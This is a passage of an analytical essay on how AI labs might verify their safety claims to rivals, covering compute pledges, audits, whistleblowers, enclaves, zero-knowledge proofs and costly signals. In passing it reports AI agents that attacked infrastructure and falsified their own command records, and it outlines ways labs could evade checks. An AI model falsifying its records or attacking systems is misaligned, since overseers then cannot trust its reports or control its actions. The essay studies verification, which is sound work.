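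Rivals shouldn't treat a correction by the lab itself as harshly as an exposure by someone else. Suppose 20% of careful labs and 40% of careless ones have a gap like Anthropic's. If the careful labs find and publish it 75% of the time, and the careless ones 25% of the time, then 15% of careful labs will publish a correction, compared with 10% of careless labs. Careful labs are then 1.5 times as likely to publish one, so publishing it counts in a lab's favour, even though the gap itself counts against it. thezvi similarly came away from the August report moderately more positive about Anthropic, on the assumption that the company had not silently left out the worst.

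The break-ins that Anthropic disclosed in July are a less flattering case. The company found and published them itself within a week of starting to look, but it started only after OpenAI's disclosure.

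## Can a lab prove how many people and how much compute it gives to safety?

Staff and computing figures seem harder to fudge than arguments about risk, because someone can count people and chips. OpenAI made the best-known promise of this kind in 2023, but its wording left a lot of room for dispute.

### OpenAI's 20% pledge

On 5 July 2023 OpenAI set up a team called Superalignment, led by its chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, and its head of alignment, Jan Leike, to work out how people could control AI systems much smarter than themselves. OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) states its compute pledge in two ways. In one version, the company is "dedicating 20% of the compute we've secured to date to this effort". The other spreads the 20% over four years and assigns it to the problem of superintelligence alignment, which OpenAI expected many teams to work on. Leike wrote that "20%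 of compute is not a small amount", according to AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023).

Ten months later, in May 2024, Sutskever and Leike left, and OpenAI disbanded the team, moving the remaining members, about 25 people, to other work in the company. Leike wrote that the team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) cites half a dozen people who knew the team's work and said it never got anything close to 20%. OpenAI set compute budgets every quarter, and executives routinely refused the team's requests for more between budgets. In April 2026, Tech Brew reported that a New Yorker investigation had put the team's share at around 1–2%, on OpenAI's oldest hardware.

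OpenAI did not answer Kahn's questions. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, publicly thanked Leike and promised rigorous testing of new models, but gave no figure for compute. That summer, after US senators asked whether OpenAI would honour the pledge, the company replied that it had committed at least 20% of its computing resources to safety over several years, and that this commitment had always applied to the whole company, not to one team.

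The 2023 announcement partly supports that reply, since OpenAI expected many teams to contribute. But OpenAI also described work on the safety of current products such as ChatGPT as additional to the new effort. "Safety" in the 2024 version is broad enough to include that product work, so OpenAI could reach 20% with much less research on superintelligence.

It is hard to show that OpenAI broke its promise, because the four years run until July 2027 and a company that planned to supply most of the compute in the last year could have started with 1–2%. Executives with such a plan would probably not have kept refusing requests from a team so far below its share. Still, in May 2024 a rival could not have proved a breach, nor could OpenAI have proved that it was on course.

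### A percentage of what?

Suppose OpenAI had 100,000 chips when it made the pledge, so a fifth was 20,000. If the fleet then doubled twice, to 400,000, those 20,000 chips would be 5% of it. Because OpenAI promised a share of the compute "secured to date", it could have kept the pledge while safety's share of the fleet fell by three-quarters.

One of Kahn's sources said that nobody ever told the team how to calculate the 20%. It could have meant 20% in each of the four years, or 5% in each. If the fleet doubles every year, from 100,000 chips in the first year to 800,000 in the fourth, the possible readings are far apart:

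| Reading of the pledge | Chips for safety | Share of all compute over four years |
|---|---|---|
| A fifth of the growing fleet | 20,000, rising to 160,000 | 20% |
| A fifth of the original fleet, every year | 20,000 | 5.3% |
| A fifth of the original fleet, split over four years | 5,000 a year | 1.3% |

Chips also differ in speed. Nvidia's H100 does roughly three times as many operations per second as its predecessor, the A100. If a lab has 80,000 H100s and 20,000 A100s and gives its safety team only the A100s, the team has a fifth of the chips but about 8% of the computing power.

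Agreeing on what counts as safety work is even harder. In 2022 OpenAI's alignment researchers used people's ratings of GPT-3's answers to train versions of the model to follow instructions. The training made the model less likely to produce toxic or invented text. It also made a much better product, and people preferred the answers of a trained model to those of an untrained one more than 100 times its size. A lab can label work like this as safety or product work, whichever suits it, because it is both.

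Suppose a lab uses 4,000 of its 100,000 chips for research with no commercial use, 3,000 for filters on its released products, and 13,000 to train models to follow instructions and refuse dangerous requests. It could truthfully report that safety gets 4%, 7% or 20% of its compute, depending on which of these uses it counts as safety.

Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose a strict rule for checking whether labs have slowed down. They count any compute that improves capability as capabilities compute, even if it also improves safety. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, would also rather count some harmless work as capabilities than miss work that speeds AI up. This strictness is sensible for checking a slowdown, because labs will relabel whatever they can. It works less well for measuring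 how careful a lab is, since a lab that used a lot of compute to make its main model honest might get no credit for it.

### Counting people

Headcounts have the same problems. The 25 people on the Superalignment team were about 3% of OpenAI's roughly 770 staff in late 2023. Fortune's *Exodus at OpenAI* (2024) reports an estimate by Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, that by August 2024 departures had cut the company's staff working on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people at most tasks) from about 30 people to 16. Neither count includes the staff who secure the company's computers or keep abuse off ChatGPT.

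Google DeepMind's main team for this work wrote in August 2024 that it had grown by 39% the year before and by 37% so far that year. At those rates it had almost doubled, but it did not give its size, so it could have grown from 10 people to 19 or from 100 to 190.

The share of a lab's staff who work on safety depends on how the lab defines safety work. Suppose a lab has 2,000 employees, including 40 alignment researchers, 60 security engineers and 100 people who handle abuse of its products. Its safety staff are 2% of the company if it counts only the alignment researchers, 5% if it adds the security engineers, and 10% if it also adds the people who handle abuse. Even the 2% would be too high if some of the researchers spent half their time on product launches.

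Headcounts are becoming less informative because AI does more of the work. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) reports Anthropic's estimate that its model Claude led about 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. Ten safety researchers with thousands of AI agents may get more done than a hundred without them, so compute should become a better measure of safety work as AI does more of it. For now, Anthropic cautions that safety research usually needs much less compute than training a frontier model, so the compute share alone does not show how much effort a lab makes, and a rival would need the headcount too.

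### A statement that somebody could check

Anthropic's September 2026 measurements included how the company divided its compute during one week, 13 to 20 July. A large training run that starts or finishes during the week could skew such a short sample, and a lab could pick a week that makes it look good. Dean and Larsen suggest a report every two weeks, based on a log of every job on the lab's chips. Each entry would record who ran the job, when, on what kind of chip and for how long.

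A checkable statement would settle the points that OpenAI left open:

| | OpenAI's pledge of 2023 | A checkable version |
|---|---|---|
| **Definition** | Work on "superintelligence alignment" by any team | Narrow safety research, product safeguards and mixed work as separate lines, with rules for borderline cases |
| **Denominator** | Compute "secured to date" | All compute in the period, including rented and idle chips, converted into one unit |
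| **Period** | Four years, with no schedule | Fixed dates that the lab cannot choose afterwards |
| **Inspection** | None mentioned | A named outsider who can read the job logs, choose the sample and publish any refusal |

The same statement could give staff numbers as full-time equivalents, so that two people who each spend half their time on safety count as one. An inspector could compare these numbers with payroll records and ask a random sample of the staff what they work on.

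Dean and Larsen also want labs to describe about 30 projects from outside capabilities research, drawn at random with larger projects more likely to be picked. If a lab had mislabelled 10% of its non-capabilities compute, a draw of 30 would include at least one mislabelled project 96% of the time. If it had mislabelled 2%, the chance would be 45%. Someone would still have to recognise from the description that the project was mislabelled.

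Dean and Larsen think a lab determined to cheat could defeat their basic method, for example by running research on another company's chips. They argue that stronger auditing could limit the error to about 6%. If that means 6% of the lab's total compute, the error is much smaller than the cut they want to verify, which would reduce capabilities research from 66% of compute to 20%. But their example lab gives only 4% to all its other research, including safety. An audit accurate enough to confirm the cut could therefore fail to detect that the lab had stopped its safety research.

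The statement should cover the whole fleet because a rival will want to know where extra safety compute came from. In the economic model in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026), a lab can take it from customers or from capability research. If the lab takes it from customers, new capabilities arrive on the same dates as before, so rivals gain no time, but the world can still become much safer. In a scenario where racing at full speed has a 75% chance of ending in catastrophe, safety work that uses compute taken from customers, most of it early, cuts the chance to 51%. The best rule Gan tested that also cut capability research lowered the chance by at most one more percentage point.

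### What an accountant would certify

A lab could ask an accounting firm to check its figures in an agreed-upon-procedures engagement. The lab and the accountant agree on a list of steps, and the accountant carries them out and reports the results. The accountant might compare the total hours in the log with the lab's chip inventory and cloud bills. They might also pick 50 jobs labelled as safety research and compare their hours with the scheduling software's records, then report that 48 jobs matched and two did not.

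The accountant gives no opinion on whether the lab's safety figure is right or whether the steps were enough to find out, so readers have to judge both themselves. If the steps did not include a search for compute outside the log, a report without exceptions is no evidence that the log covers all the lab's compute. The accountant in this example also takes the label "safety research" as given. In a more demanding engagement, called an examination, the accountant gathers enough evidence to give an opinion on the whole statement, but this requires agreed criteria for what counts as safety.

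A rival should therefore read the list of steps before the firm's name. Even so, the cheaper report would rule out invented totals and bad arithmetic, and it would expose some gaps in the log. Special hardware might one day make the log harder to forge. Anthropic dropped METR's planned check of its compute split, which could have gone further because METR's staff can also judge what a job was for.

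### A blog post and a prospectus

OpenAI published its pledge on its website, where a company that makes a false promise or breaks one risks little beyond its reputation. A company that sells shares to the American public risks more by what it writes in its registration statement, the legal filing that contains the prospectus. Investors can sue under the Securities Act of 1933 over a false statement of an important fact, or over an omission that makes the filing misleading, without proving that the company meant to mislead them. The company's directors and the banks that sell the shares are also liable unless they can show that they took reasonable care, so they have a reason to ask where a number came from.

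This makes a specific claim that could be false, such as "we used 8% of our compute for safety research last year", more credible. It adds much less to "we are committed to safety". The law also protects investors, not rivals. If a lab exaggerated its safety spending and its share price did not fall when the truth came out, investors would have little to claim.

Anthropic filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) on 26 October 2026. The cover describes Anthropic as a public benefit corporation, which must balance its stockholders' financial interests against the interests of the people it affects and its purpose of developing AI responsibly. A trust whose members have no financial stake generally elects most of the board. *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) reports that the risk section runs to 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 in Meta's filing. *Anthropic's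 S-1 risk factors include human extinction, the Pentagon* (Nolan, 2026) says the section warns that the technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity".

These passages describe Anthropic's purpose, who controls it and the dangers of its products, but none measures its safety effort. Companies print warnings partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so a careless lab would print them too. Chakravorti (2026) complained in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors* that the filing covers the dangers to investors at length but hardly mentions those to everyone else. According to its cover, the prospectus is also incomplete, and no regulator has vouched for its accuracy.

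Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thought Anthropic was playing down its willingness to pay real costs for safety. A company selling shares has a reason to do that, because investors may see those costs as lost profit. Rivals could therefore take a large safety budget more seriously if a lab reported it in a prospectus.

Dean and Larsen would start with the safety framework that California's SB 53, a 2025 law, requires large developers to publish, and move the compute figures to financial filings as soon as possible. SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million for a violation. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 at $16.8 billion, or about $1 million every eight minutes.

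### Staff as witnesses

Most of what outsiders know about OpenAI's pledge came from its staff. They could see refused requests and changed priorities that a published percentage would not have shown. But they had grievances and a limited view. Almost every research team wants more compute, and in part, Leike wrote his farewell posts to urge colleagues to change the company, as Goldman (2024) reported. Kahn's sources disagreed about when the trouble began. Five said it worsened after Sutskever's failed attempt to remove Altman in November 2023, while another said the team had lacked compute from the start.

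Six people who describe the same team are not independent witnesses. Similarly, two watchdog groups compiled "The OpenAI Files" from legal documents, press coverage and insiders' accounts, according to Fortune (2025), so a reader who counts both this dossier and the articles it draws on counts some of the evidence twice.

Kahn's sources stayed anonymous because they feared for their jobs or their shares. OpenAI had made departing staff sign agreements that let it take back shares they had already earned if they criticised the company or mentioned that they were barred from doing so. Altman said he had not known about this term, called it embarrassing and said OpenAI had never used it. The company soon released former staff from it.

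Such agreements also make silence much weaker evidence that a lab is careful. Suppose 20 safety researchers leave a lab, and each has a 3% chance of complaining in public if the lab is careful and a 15% chance if it is careless. The chance that all 20 stay silent is 54% at the careful lab and 4% at the careless one, so their silence is evidence with a strength of about 14. If a contract stops nine out of ten complaints, those chances become 94% and 74%, and the strength falls to 1.3. A careful lab that wants rivals to believe it should therefore let its former staff talk.

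In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They asked AI companies to drop such agreements and not to punish people who raised concerns about risk. Several signed anonymously. Far more people signed the 2026 statement on pacing the frontier. That took less courage, because senior people from the major Western labs signed it too, as Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, noted. The statement shows that many staff worry about the race, but not how careful any one lab is.

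California's SB 53 now protects whistleblowers whose job is to assess or manage the risk of serious safety incidents. It covers them when they report a catastrophic danger or a breach of the law to the state's attorney general, a federal authority or the right people in their own company. The law does not list rivals or newspapers, so other labs may never hear of the report. A product engineer who notices that a monitor is off may also not qualify for protection.

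Publishing safety figures in financial filings would give more employees a reason to report false ones. The Securities and Exchange Commission pays whistleblowers 10–30% of the money it collects in large cases, and its rules say companies may not stop staff from contacting it. An engineer who knew that the safety figure in a prospectus was false could report it and might be paid. But the legal protections do not remove the fear of dismissal, which OpenAI's unexplained firing of three safety staff in October 2026 has probably increased.

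### What a true figure leaves out

Even if all these checks work and a rival learns beyond doubt that a lab gives 10% of its compute to safety, the lab may have spent that compute on research that wins praise while neglecting its internal monitoring, as the multitask problem predicts. Anthropic's systems for monitoring its own AI agents flag about 100,000 transcripts a week for further checks, and people review the 50 or so with the highest priority, according to IT之家. Knowing exactly how much compute those systems use would not tell a rival whether reviewing 50 is enough, or what the staff do when they find something.

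A careless lab with plenty of chips can also give a respectable share of its compute to safety. If 60% of careful labs and 40% of careless ones gave at least a tenth, confirming that a lab did so would be evidence of care with a strength of only 1.5 (60% divided by 40%).

A very low figure is more informative. If 5% of careful labs and 30% of careless ones gave less than 2% to safety, a figure that low would have a strength of 1/6. Labs will rarely volunteer such a figure, so the figures are most useful when labs have to publish them on a fixed schedule. If OpenAI had reported its safety compute every quarter from July 2023, its rivals could have seen the shortfall by the end of that year, while Leike and Sutskever still worked there.

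## Can a lab prove its claims without giving away secrets?

A compute log detailed enough to convince a rival would also reveal which experiments the lab thinks are worth running. Anthropic gave a similar reason for its redactions to METR's report. Harack (2026) observes in *AI Verification* that competition limits what companies and states will reveal. Human inspectors are a risk because nobody can guarantee what they will remember or pass on. But people can read every byte of a computer program in advance and confirm that it outputs only the agreed result.

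Evaluators also have secrets to protect. A test of what a model knows about biological weapons may contain dangerous knowledge, and a lab that has seen the questions can train its model to pass. Cryptography and special hardware can protect both sides' secrets, but only when the lab is proving certain kinds of claims.

### Fixing a record now

A cryptographic commitment lets a lab prove later that it hasn't changed a record, without showing the record to anyone now. The lab runs the record through a hash function, which turns any file into a short string of characters, and publishes the string. Changing one letter of the file produces a different string, and nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same string. If an auditor later asks for the record, the lab hands it over and the auditor hashes it again. A match with the published string shows that the record hasn't changed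 since the lab published it.

The lab adds a long random number to each short record before hashing it. Otherwise, if a record can only be "monitor on" or "monitor off", a rival could hash both and see which one matches.

A lab can also commit to a whole archive and reveal a single entry. It hashes every entry, then keeps hashing the results in pairs until one string is left. In an archive of a million entries, the lab can prove that one of them was there from the start by revealing that entry and 20 intermediate hashes.

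If OpenAI had published such a string every week for its register of internal tests, investigators of the attack on Hugging Face would have known that nobody had since edited the June entries, but not whether those entries were true or complete. OpenAI's agents had falsified some of their command records, and a commitment would have preserved the false versions. A lab could also commit to two versions of a record and later reveal the more flattering one, so it should publish exactly one string for each period.

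### Running a test on hidden weights

Confidential computing lets a lab and an evaluator run a test together without showing each other the model or the questions. The test runs in an enclave, a protected part of a chip that keeps its memory encrypted even against the owner of the machine. Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, describe the procedure:

1. The manufacturer builds a secret number into each chip, which the chip uses to sign statements. The manufacturer also publishes certificates, so anyone can check that a signature came from a genuine chip.
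2. When the enclave starts, the chip hashes each layer of software as it loads, and signs the results.
3. The lab and the evaluator each compare these hashes with those of the software they have agreed to trust. Each also includes a fresh random number in its request, so that nobody can answer with an old report.
4. If everything matches, the lab sends in its weights and the evaluator sends in its questions, both encrypted.
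5. The enclave runs the test, releases the result and shuts down.

The lab may also want to hide parts of the code that runs its model. It can black out those parts, while a checking tool confirms that they call only basic mathematical functions from an approved list, none of which can send data out of the enclave.

OpenMined, a non-profit that writes software for this purpose, tried an early version in 2024 with Anthropic and the UK AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute). *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, describes how researchers first wrote their test using made-up stand-ins for the model and data. Staff at both organisations then approved the code, and only the researcher who had started the test received the result. In 2026 OpenMined's software ran a test on a commercial model for the first time, with Google DeepMind, the AI Verification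 and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) and Singapore's AI safety institute.

| | 2024 pilot | 2026 pilot |
|---|---|---|
| **Model** | GPT-2, a small public model standing in for Anthropic's own | Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, whose weights are secret |
| **Test** | Five rows of a public biology dataset | Unreleased prompts from the safety benchmark AILuminate, and others from Singapore |
| **What the lab saw** | The test code | Neither the prompts nor the model's replies |
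| **What the evaluator saw** | The test code and the model's full design | Not the weights, nor all of the code |
| **Who vouched for the enclave** | Microsoft and NVIDIA | Google |

The 2024 pilot showed that two organisations could agree on a computation and run it in an enclave. Approving and running it took 28 minutes and 3 seconds, of which only 1 minute and 11 seconds was machine time. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* acknowledges that the pilot protected no real secrets. The pilot also produced no evidence about the safety of Anthropic's models.

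The 2026 pilot protected real secrets, but Google owned the model, the cloud and the service that signed and verified the enclave's report. An enclave is trustworthy as long as the cloud provider and the chip manufacturer don't collude against its users. Some of Google's code also stayed closed to inspection because rewriting it would have taken too much engineering, and AVERI accepted this. The arrangement may well satisfy an evaluator that wants to keep its prompts from leaking, but a rival that suspects Google of faking a result would want another company to host the enclave and verify its report.

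Anyone who owns the machine can also attack it physically. According to noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference*, NVIDIA's paper on its H100 chip excludes "sophisticated physical attacks" from the threats its confidential computing protects against. A lab that wanted to cheat would have the chips in its own building and plenty of time to attack them.

It is less clear how soon the method will work for the largest models. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues wrote that it first needed significant efficiency improvements. Trask and colleagues put the computing overhead at under 5% and attributed most of the delay to legal agreements and code review. But their pilot used a single H100, and a frontier model needs many linked machines, all of which would have to be in the protected system.

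### Proving which model answered

A zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else. For a language model, the statement might be that weights with a certain published fingerprint produced a certain reply.

Roughly, the lab writes out every step of the calculation and encodes it so that a single wrong step would cause errors almost everywhere. It commits to the encoded version, and a hash of that commitment determines a few random places to check. The lab can't predict these places, so it can't confine its errors to places that won't be checked. Random numbers mixed into the calculation hide the weights, which is essential for a closed model. *Sable* (2026) presents a proof system without this masking and warns that about 20,000 such proofs would leak a model's weights.

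Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) introduced a system called FlashProve on 2 November. Researchers at Anthropic built it with colleagues at several universities and companies, and tested it on Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, an open model with 400 billion parameters. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, gives the costs:

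| Step | Cost |
|---|---|
| Committing to the weights | About 39 minutes, once for roughly 16 million requests |
| Making proofs | About 110 tokens (word fragments) a second on one H100 |
| Size of a proof for a 1,024-token request | 18.78 MB |
| Checking that proof | About 17 seconds on an ordinary processor |
| Total computing time on the chips | 72 to 94 times that of running the model normally |

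The only earlier proof for the same model took 14.3 hours for 1,000 tokens (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic's FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you*). FlashProve runs at 110 tokens a second, so it needs about nine seconds.

Even so, proving every reply a lab sells would take too much computation. Proving the answers in a safety test would take much less. Suppose an evaluator sends 10,000 short questions, and the lab commits to all its answers before the evaluator picks 300 of them at random. If another model wrote 1% of the answers, the evaluator has a 95% chance of picking at least one of those, which the lab could not prove. At FlashProve's speed, one H100 could make all 300 proofs in about 47 minutes.

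This works only for short questions, because FlashProve can't handle more than 1,024 tokens per request (Razzaq, 2026, *Anthropic Releases FlashProve*). A test in which an agent spends hours trying to break into a computer uses far more, and tests of this kind are the ones that went wrong at OpenAI.

Labs run their models with floating-point arithmetic, which rounds numbers slightly at every step. Song (2026) points out in *FlashProve-Next* that systems like FlashProve instead prove a version of the model that uses whole numbers. The outputs of the two versions can diverge over a long text, so an honest lab may be unable to prove a reply that its model really gave.

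Song's own system checks random pieces of the calculation that the lab ran. With its standard settings, a lab could get just under half of the calculation wrong every time and still pass. The checks are enough to catch a lab that swaps in a cheaper model, which changes nearly all of the calculation, but not one that tampers with a small part. Lowering the limit from half to a tenth would make a proof take about 6.6 times as much computation. Song has made complete proofs only for small models.

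Anthropic called FlashProve "intermediate progress". Neither Anthropic nor any other lab plans to use it in its products, according to *Anthropic працює над системою для підтвердження ідентичності моделей штучного інтелекту* (Сизов, 2026). Anthropic's team also won't promise that its paper, machine-checked proofs and running code all describe the same system.

### Checking a training run

None of this reveals how the lab made the model. To check that, a verifier can use checkpoints, the copies of the weights that a lab saves during training. Running the same training program on the same data from one checkpoint should produce the next. In 2021 Hengrui Jia and colleagues proposed a scheme called proof-of-learning, in which the lab logs its checkpoints and data, and the verifier reruns the training between some of the checkpoints.

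Suppose a log has 1,000 stretches and the verifier repeats 30 of them, which takes 3% as much computing as the whole run. If the lab faked 100 of the stretches, the verifier has a 96% chance of repeating at least one of the fakes. If it faked only ten, the chance is 26%.

Repeating a stretch of training never gives exactly the same weights, because chips round differently, so the verifier has to accept small differences. Other researchers soon used this tolerance to forge logs that would pass, using much less computation than training takes. In 2023 Yonadav Shavit proposed a hardware safeguard in which chips would occasionally save a hash of the weights they were working on, and inspectors would compare the hashes from a sample of chips with the lab's log. A forged log would then have to match the hashes saved during the run.

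The verifier needs the weights, the data and the training program, which are a lab's most valuable secrets. The check would therefore have to run in an enclave, or somewhere else that both sides trust.

Checking one run also doesn't show that the lab did no others. Brundage and colleagues suggest accounting for how a lab used its computing power, which would limit the size of any system it could be hiding. If a lab has 100,000 chips and can account for 8.5 million of the 9 million chip-days in a 90-day period, the remaining 500,000 would keep about 5,600 chips busy for the whole period. That is too few for the lab's largest training run, but plenty for a smaller model or for months of unmonitored tests. The limit also fails if the lab secretly rents chips elsewhere. And these records don't show whether a job was safety work, since labs disagree about what that means.

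### One claim from start to finish

Suppose a lab wants to prove to a rival that its new model passed a biology test on 1 March, and that this is the model it has sold since 15 March. It could combine these methods:

1. In February an outside evaluator publishes a hash of its questions, its scoring rules and the pass mark. Nobody can now change the test to suit the result.
2. The lab publishes a fingerprint of the model's weights and of the hidden instructions that customers never see.
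3. On 1 March the lab and the evaluator load the model and the test into an enclave on a third company's premises. The program checks both against the published strings and runs the test. The chip signs a statement with the two strings and the score.
4. The lab posts the statement the same day in a public log that it can't backdate.
5. After 15 March the rival buys access as an ordinary customer and sends 60 questions. Only after receiving the replies does it ask for proofs that the fingerprinted model wrote them. If the lab answers 5% of requests with another model, the rival has a 95% chance of catching at least one.

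The rival would never see the weights or the questions. The order in step 5 matters because a lab that knew which customers wanted proofs could use the tested model only for them.

No lab could do all of this today. One obstacle is that the enclave would test the model as it really runs, while FlashProve's proof would cover the whole-number version. The lab would also have to prove that the two versions behave alike.

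The model is also only part of the product. OpenAI's model was far less likely to attack infrastructure when it ran with ChatGPT's instructions and software, so testing the model alone may misrepresent what customers use. Filters are harder to include in a proof because they are often separate models. Song's first version leaves them out, although a lab could commit to each filter separately. Anthropic's biology filters were off for 11 months on its contractors' platforms, and a proof that covered only the main model would still have passed during that time.

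### What the lab could leave out

Even a flawless proof would not show that the lab had reported every model, test and result. Trask and colleagues mention a lab that tested 27 private versions of a model on a public leaderboard and published only the best score.

A lab could test many versions of its model and publish only a passing result, much as a company could approach several auditors and publish only the best report. If each version of a careless lab's model has an independent 10% chance of passing a test, the lab has a 94% chance of at least one pass if it can try 27 versions. The proof of that pass would be genuine, but the pass would be almost worthless as evidence.

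Secret questions offer some protection. If the lab can't run the test without the evaluator, the evaluator knows how many times the test was run and can publish the number. The lab might still practise on similar questions, or go to another evaluator after a bad result. It could also have a second model that it uses only internally and never submits for evaluation.

A lab's proof can't make an easy test harder, either. The easy audit in the first example had a strength of 1.5. If half the careless labs that fail it could fake a pass, the strength would drop to 1.1. Cryptography could stop the fakes, but it couldn't raise the strength above 1.5.

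The rival also would not know whether the model had behaved unusually well because it recognised the test, or what the lab's managers would have done about a bad score.

### When the rival is in another country

American labs can at least read the same METR reports and sue in the same courts. A Chinese developer can't count on either, and OpenAI can't send an auditor into a Chinese lab. Chinese companies often release their models' weights, and each side can test the models the other releases this way, but these tests reveal little about how carefully the developer made the model.

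*Verification for International AI Governance*, a 2025 University of Oxford report by Harack, Trager and colleagues, examines how states could check one another. Satellite images and intelligence can reveal new power lines and data centres without the other side's cooperation, but they don't reliably show what the computers inside are doing. The other side has to help show that, for example by admitting inspectors, giving access to its staff or allowing special hardware next to its chips. Harack and colleagues would combine several kinds of evidence because each has weaknesses.

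The report estimates which agreements states could verify:

| Agreement | Verifiable in 2025? | After five years of serious effort? |
|---|---|---|
| Share knowledge of AI risks | Yes, if the sender accepts the risk of misuse | The same |
| Pool resources for a shared goal | Yes | Yes |
| Detect and respond to emergencies in computer systems | No | Maybe |
| Regulate what data centres compute | No | Yes |
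| Regulate AI-enabled weapons | Very limited | Limited |

A promise not to cut corners in training or testing mostly falls under the fourth row, so it would have been unverifiable in 2025. Sharing safety knowledge is easier to verify but may not make anyone more careful. Trager argues in *Prioritizing Technical Governance Investments* that competitors who learn to make a system safer at the same level of performance may use the gain to push performance further. They are less likely to if they can check that the others are holding back too.

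Harack and colleagues made pessimistic assumptions, which makes the report's "yes" for data centres more robust. They assumed that developers could train large models across many small data centres, so inspectors would have to cover those too. But the estimate depends on governments paying for years of work and then, which may be harder, letting a foreign power's equipment into their data centres.

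Ordinary enclaves would probably not be secure enough. Harack thinks they are good enough to begin verifying commercial models, but would not rely on them if the United States or China tried hard to break in. Intel, AMD and NVIDIA are also American, so a Chinese lab that accepted their chips' signatures would be trusting companies under its rival's jurisdiction. An American lab would have the same worry about Huawei's chips. With zero-knowledge proofs, the checker needs to trust only the mathematics and its own computer.

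The Oxford report proposes a neutral data centre that both countries inspect and guard. A lab would do its normal work at home, on machines with simple added hardware that records a commitment to each computation as it happens. Later it would take its records to the neutral site, where the commitments would expose any substituted records. A program that both sides had read would check the records against the agreed rules and release only the verdict. This would keep the lab's methods and the other side's test questions secret. But every relevant machine would need this hardware, or the lab could do careless work on the machines without it.

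*Safety of AI needs proof, not promises* (Dong, 2026) explains why Beijing and Washington find each other's assurances unconvincing. Dong Ting, who teaches at Tsinghua University in Beijing, writes that an evaluation system based on American companies' closed models looks to Beijing inseparable from those companies' interests. In this view, terms such as "safety case" and "responsible scaling" have also helped to shield American firms and justify export controls. A safety pledge that no outsider can check does little to reassure Washington, however sincere it is. Dong rejects rebuilding trust first and cooperating afterwards, since Cold War arms control used seismic monitoring, satellites and inspections because the two sides distrusted each other.

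This is one scholar's account, and it covers American motives in much more detail than Chinese ones. It identifies two separate complaints. Washington complains that evidence is missing, which commitments and proofs could partly fix. Beijing objects to who writes the test and decides what counts as passing, and even a perfect proof that a Chinese model had failed an American test would not address that objection.

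Dong wants scientists from both countries and elsewhere to design the tests jointly. Commitments offer a way to do this even though the questions must stay secret from the labs. The two sides could agree publicly on the subjects and the scoring, each write half of the questions, and publish only hashes of them. Once they retired a test, they could reveal the questions, and each side could check whether the other's half had been fair. They would still have to agree on a pass mark, and Dong expects disputes over red lines and the origin of test data to continue.

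## When does bearing a cost make a safety claim believable?

Audits, compute logs and cryptographic proofs all require someone to inspect a lab's work. A lab can also try to win trust by visibly giving something up, such as sales or a lead over its competitors. Even a developer in Beijing can see that an American lab has held back a product. Such a sacrifice is a costly signal if others believe it because a careless lab would lose too much by imitating it.

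The economist Michael Spence set out the idea in 1973, using education as the example. Employers can't see how able an applicant is, but they can infer it from a degree, even if the course taught nothing useful, as long as less able students would find the course too hard to finish.

### When a signal separates careful labs from careless ones

Suppose being believed is worth 10 to any lab, because its rivals take more care and good recruits apply. Whether a signal works depends on what it costs each kind of lab:

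| Cost to a careful lab | Cost to a careless lab | Who sends the signal? |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 14 | Only the careful lab, which gains 4; the careless lab would lose 4 |
| 6 | 6 | Both, since each gains 4 |
| 14 | 14 | Neither, since each would lose 4 |

The signal separates careful labs from careless ones only if being believed is worth more than the signal costs a careful lab and less than it costs a careless one. If both can send it for 6, it has a strength of 1 and rivals learn nothing from it. A high cost is not enough by itself. If a lab publicly burned a billion dollars, rivals would learn that it had the money, but not whether it was careful.

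A safety signal usually costs a careful lab less than a careless one because the careful lab was going to do most of the work anyway. A careful lab that opens its test records to inspectors loses some staff time, while a careless one must first fix its testing or let the inspectors see how bad it is. *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (2023) uses "fakeability" for how easily a lab can send a signal without doing what the signal stands for.

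Real signals rarely separate careful labs from careless ones perfectly. If sending the signal cost half of all careless labs 6 and the other half 14, every careful lab and half the careless ones would send it. Careful labs would then be twice as likely to send it as careless ones, giving it a strength of 2, which is just enough to bring an undecided rival to the threshold. The signal also weakens as trust becomes more valuable. If being believed were worth 20, even the careless labs facing a cost of 14 would send it.

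A careless lab may also gain more from being believed than a careful lab does. In the earlier example of two labs, each gets 2 if both cut corners. A lab that means to be careful gains 2 by convincing its rival, because both then get 4. A lab that convinces its rival and then cuts corners alone gets 5, a gain of 3. If sending the signal lowers both labs' payoffs by the same amount, the careless lab will send it whenever the careful lab would.

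### Four ways to pay

*Decoding Intentions* (2023), from the Georgetown University technology policy centre CSET, describes four kinds of costly signal, with examples from AI. The four kinds differ in when the sender bears the cost and whether its later conduct changes that cost.

| Mechanism | When the lab pays | Example |
|---|---|---|
| **Tying hands** | Later, and only if it breaks its word | A public commitment to test its models |
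| **Sunk costs** | Now, whatever it does later | Building large testing facilities |
| **Installment costs** | Later, whatever it does | Accounting continuously for the use of chips in its data centres |
| **Reducible costs** | Now, but it can earn some of the money back | Investing in models whose workings people can interpret |

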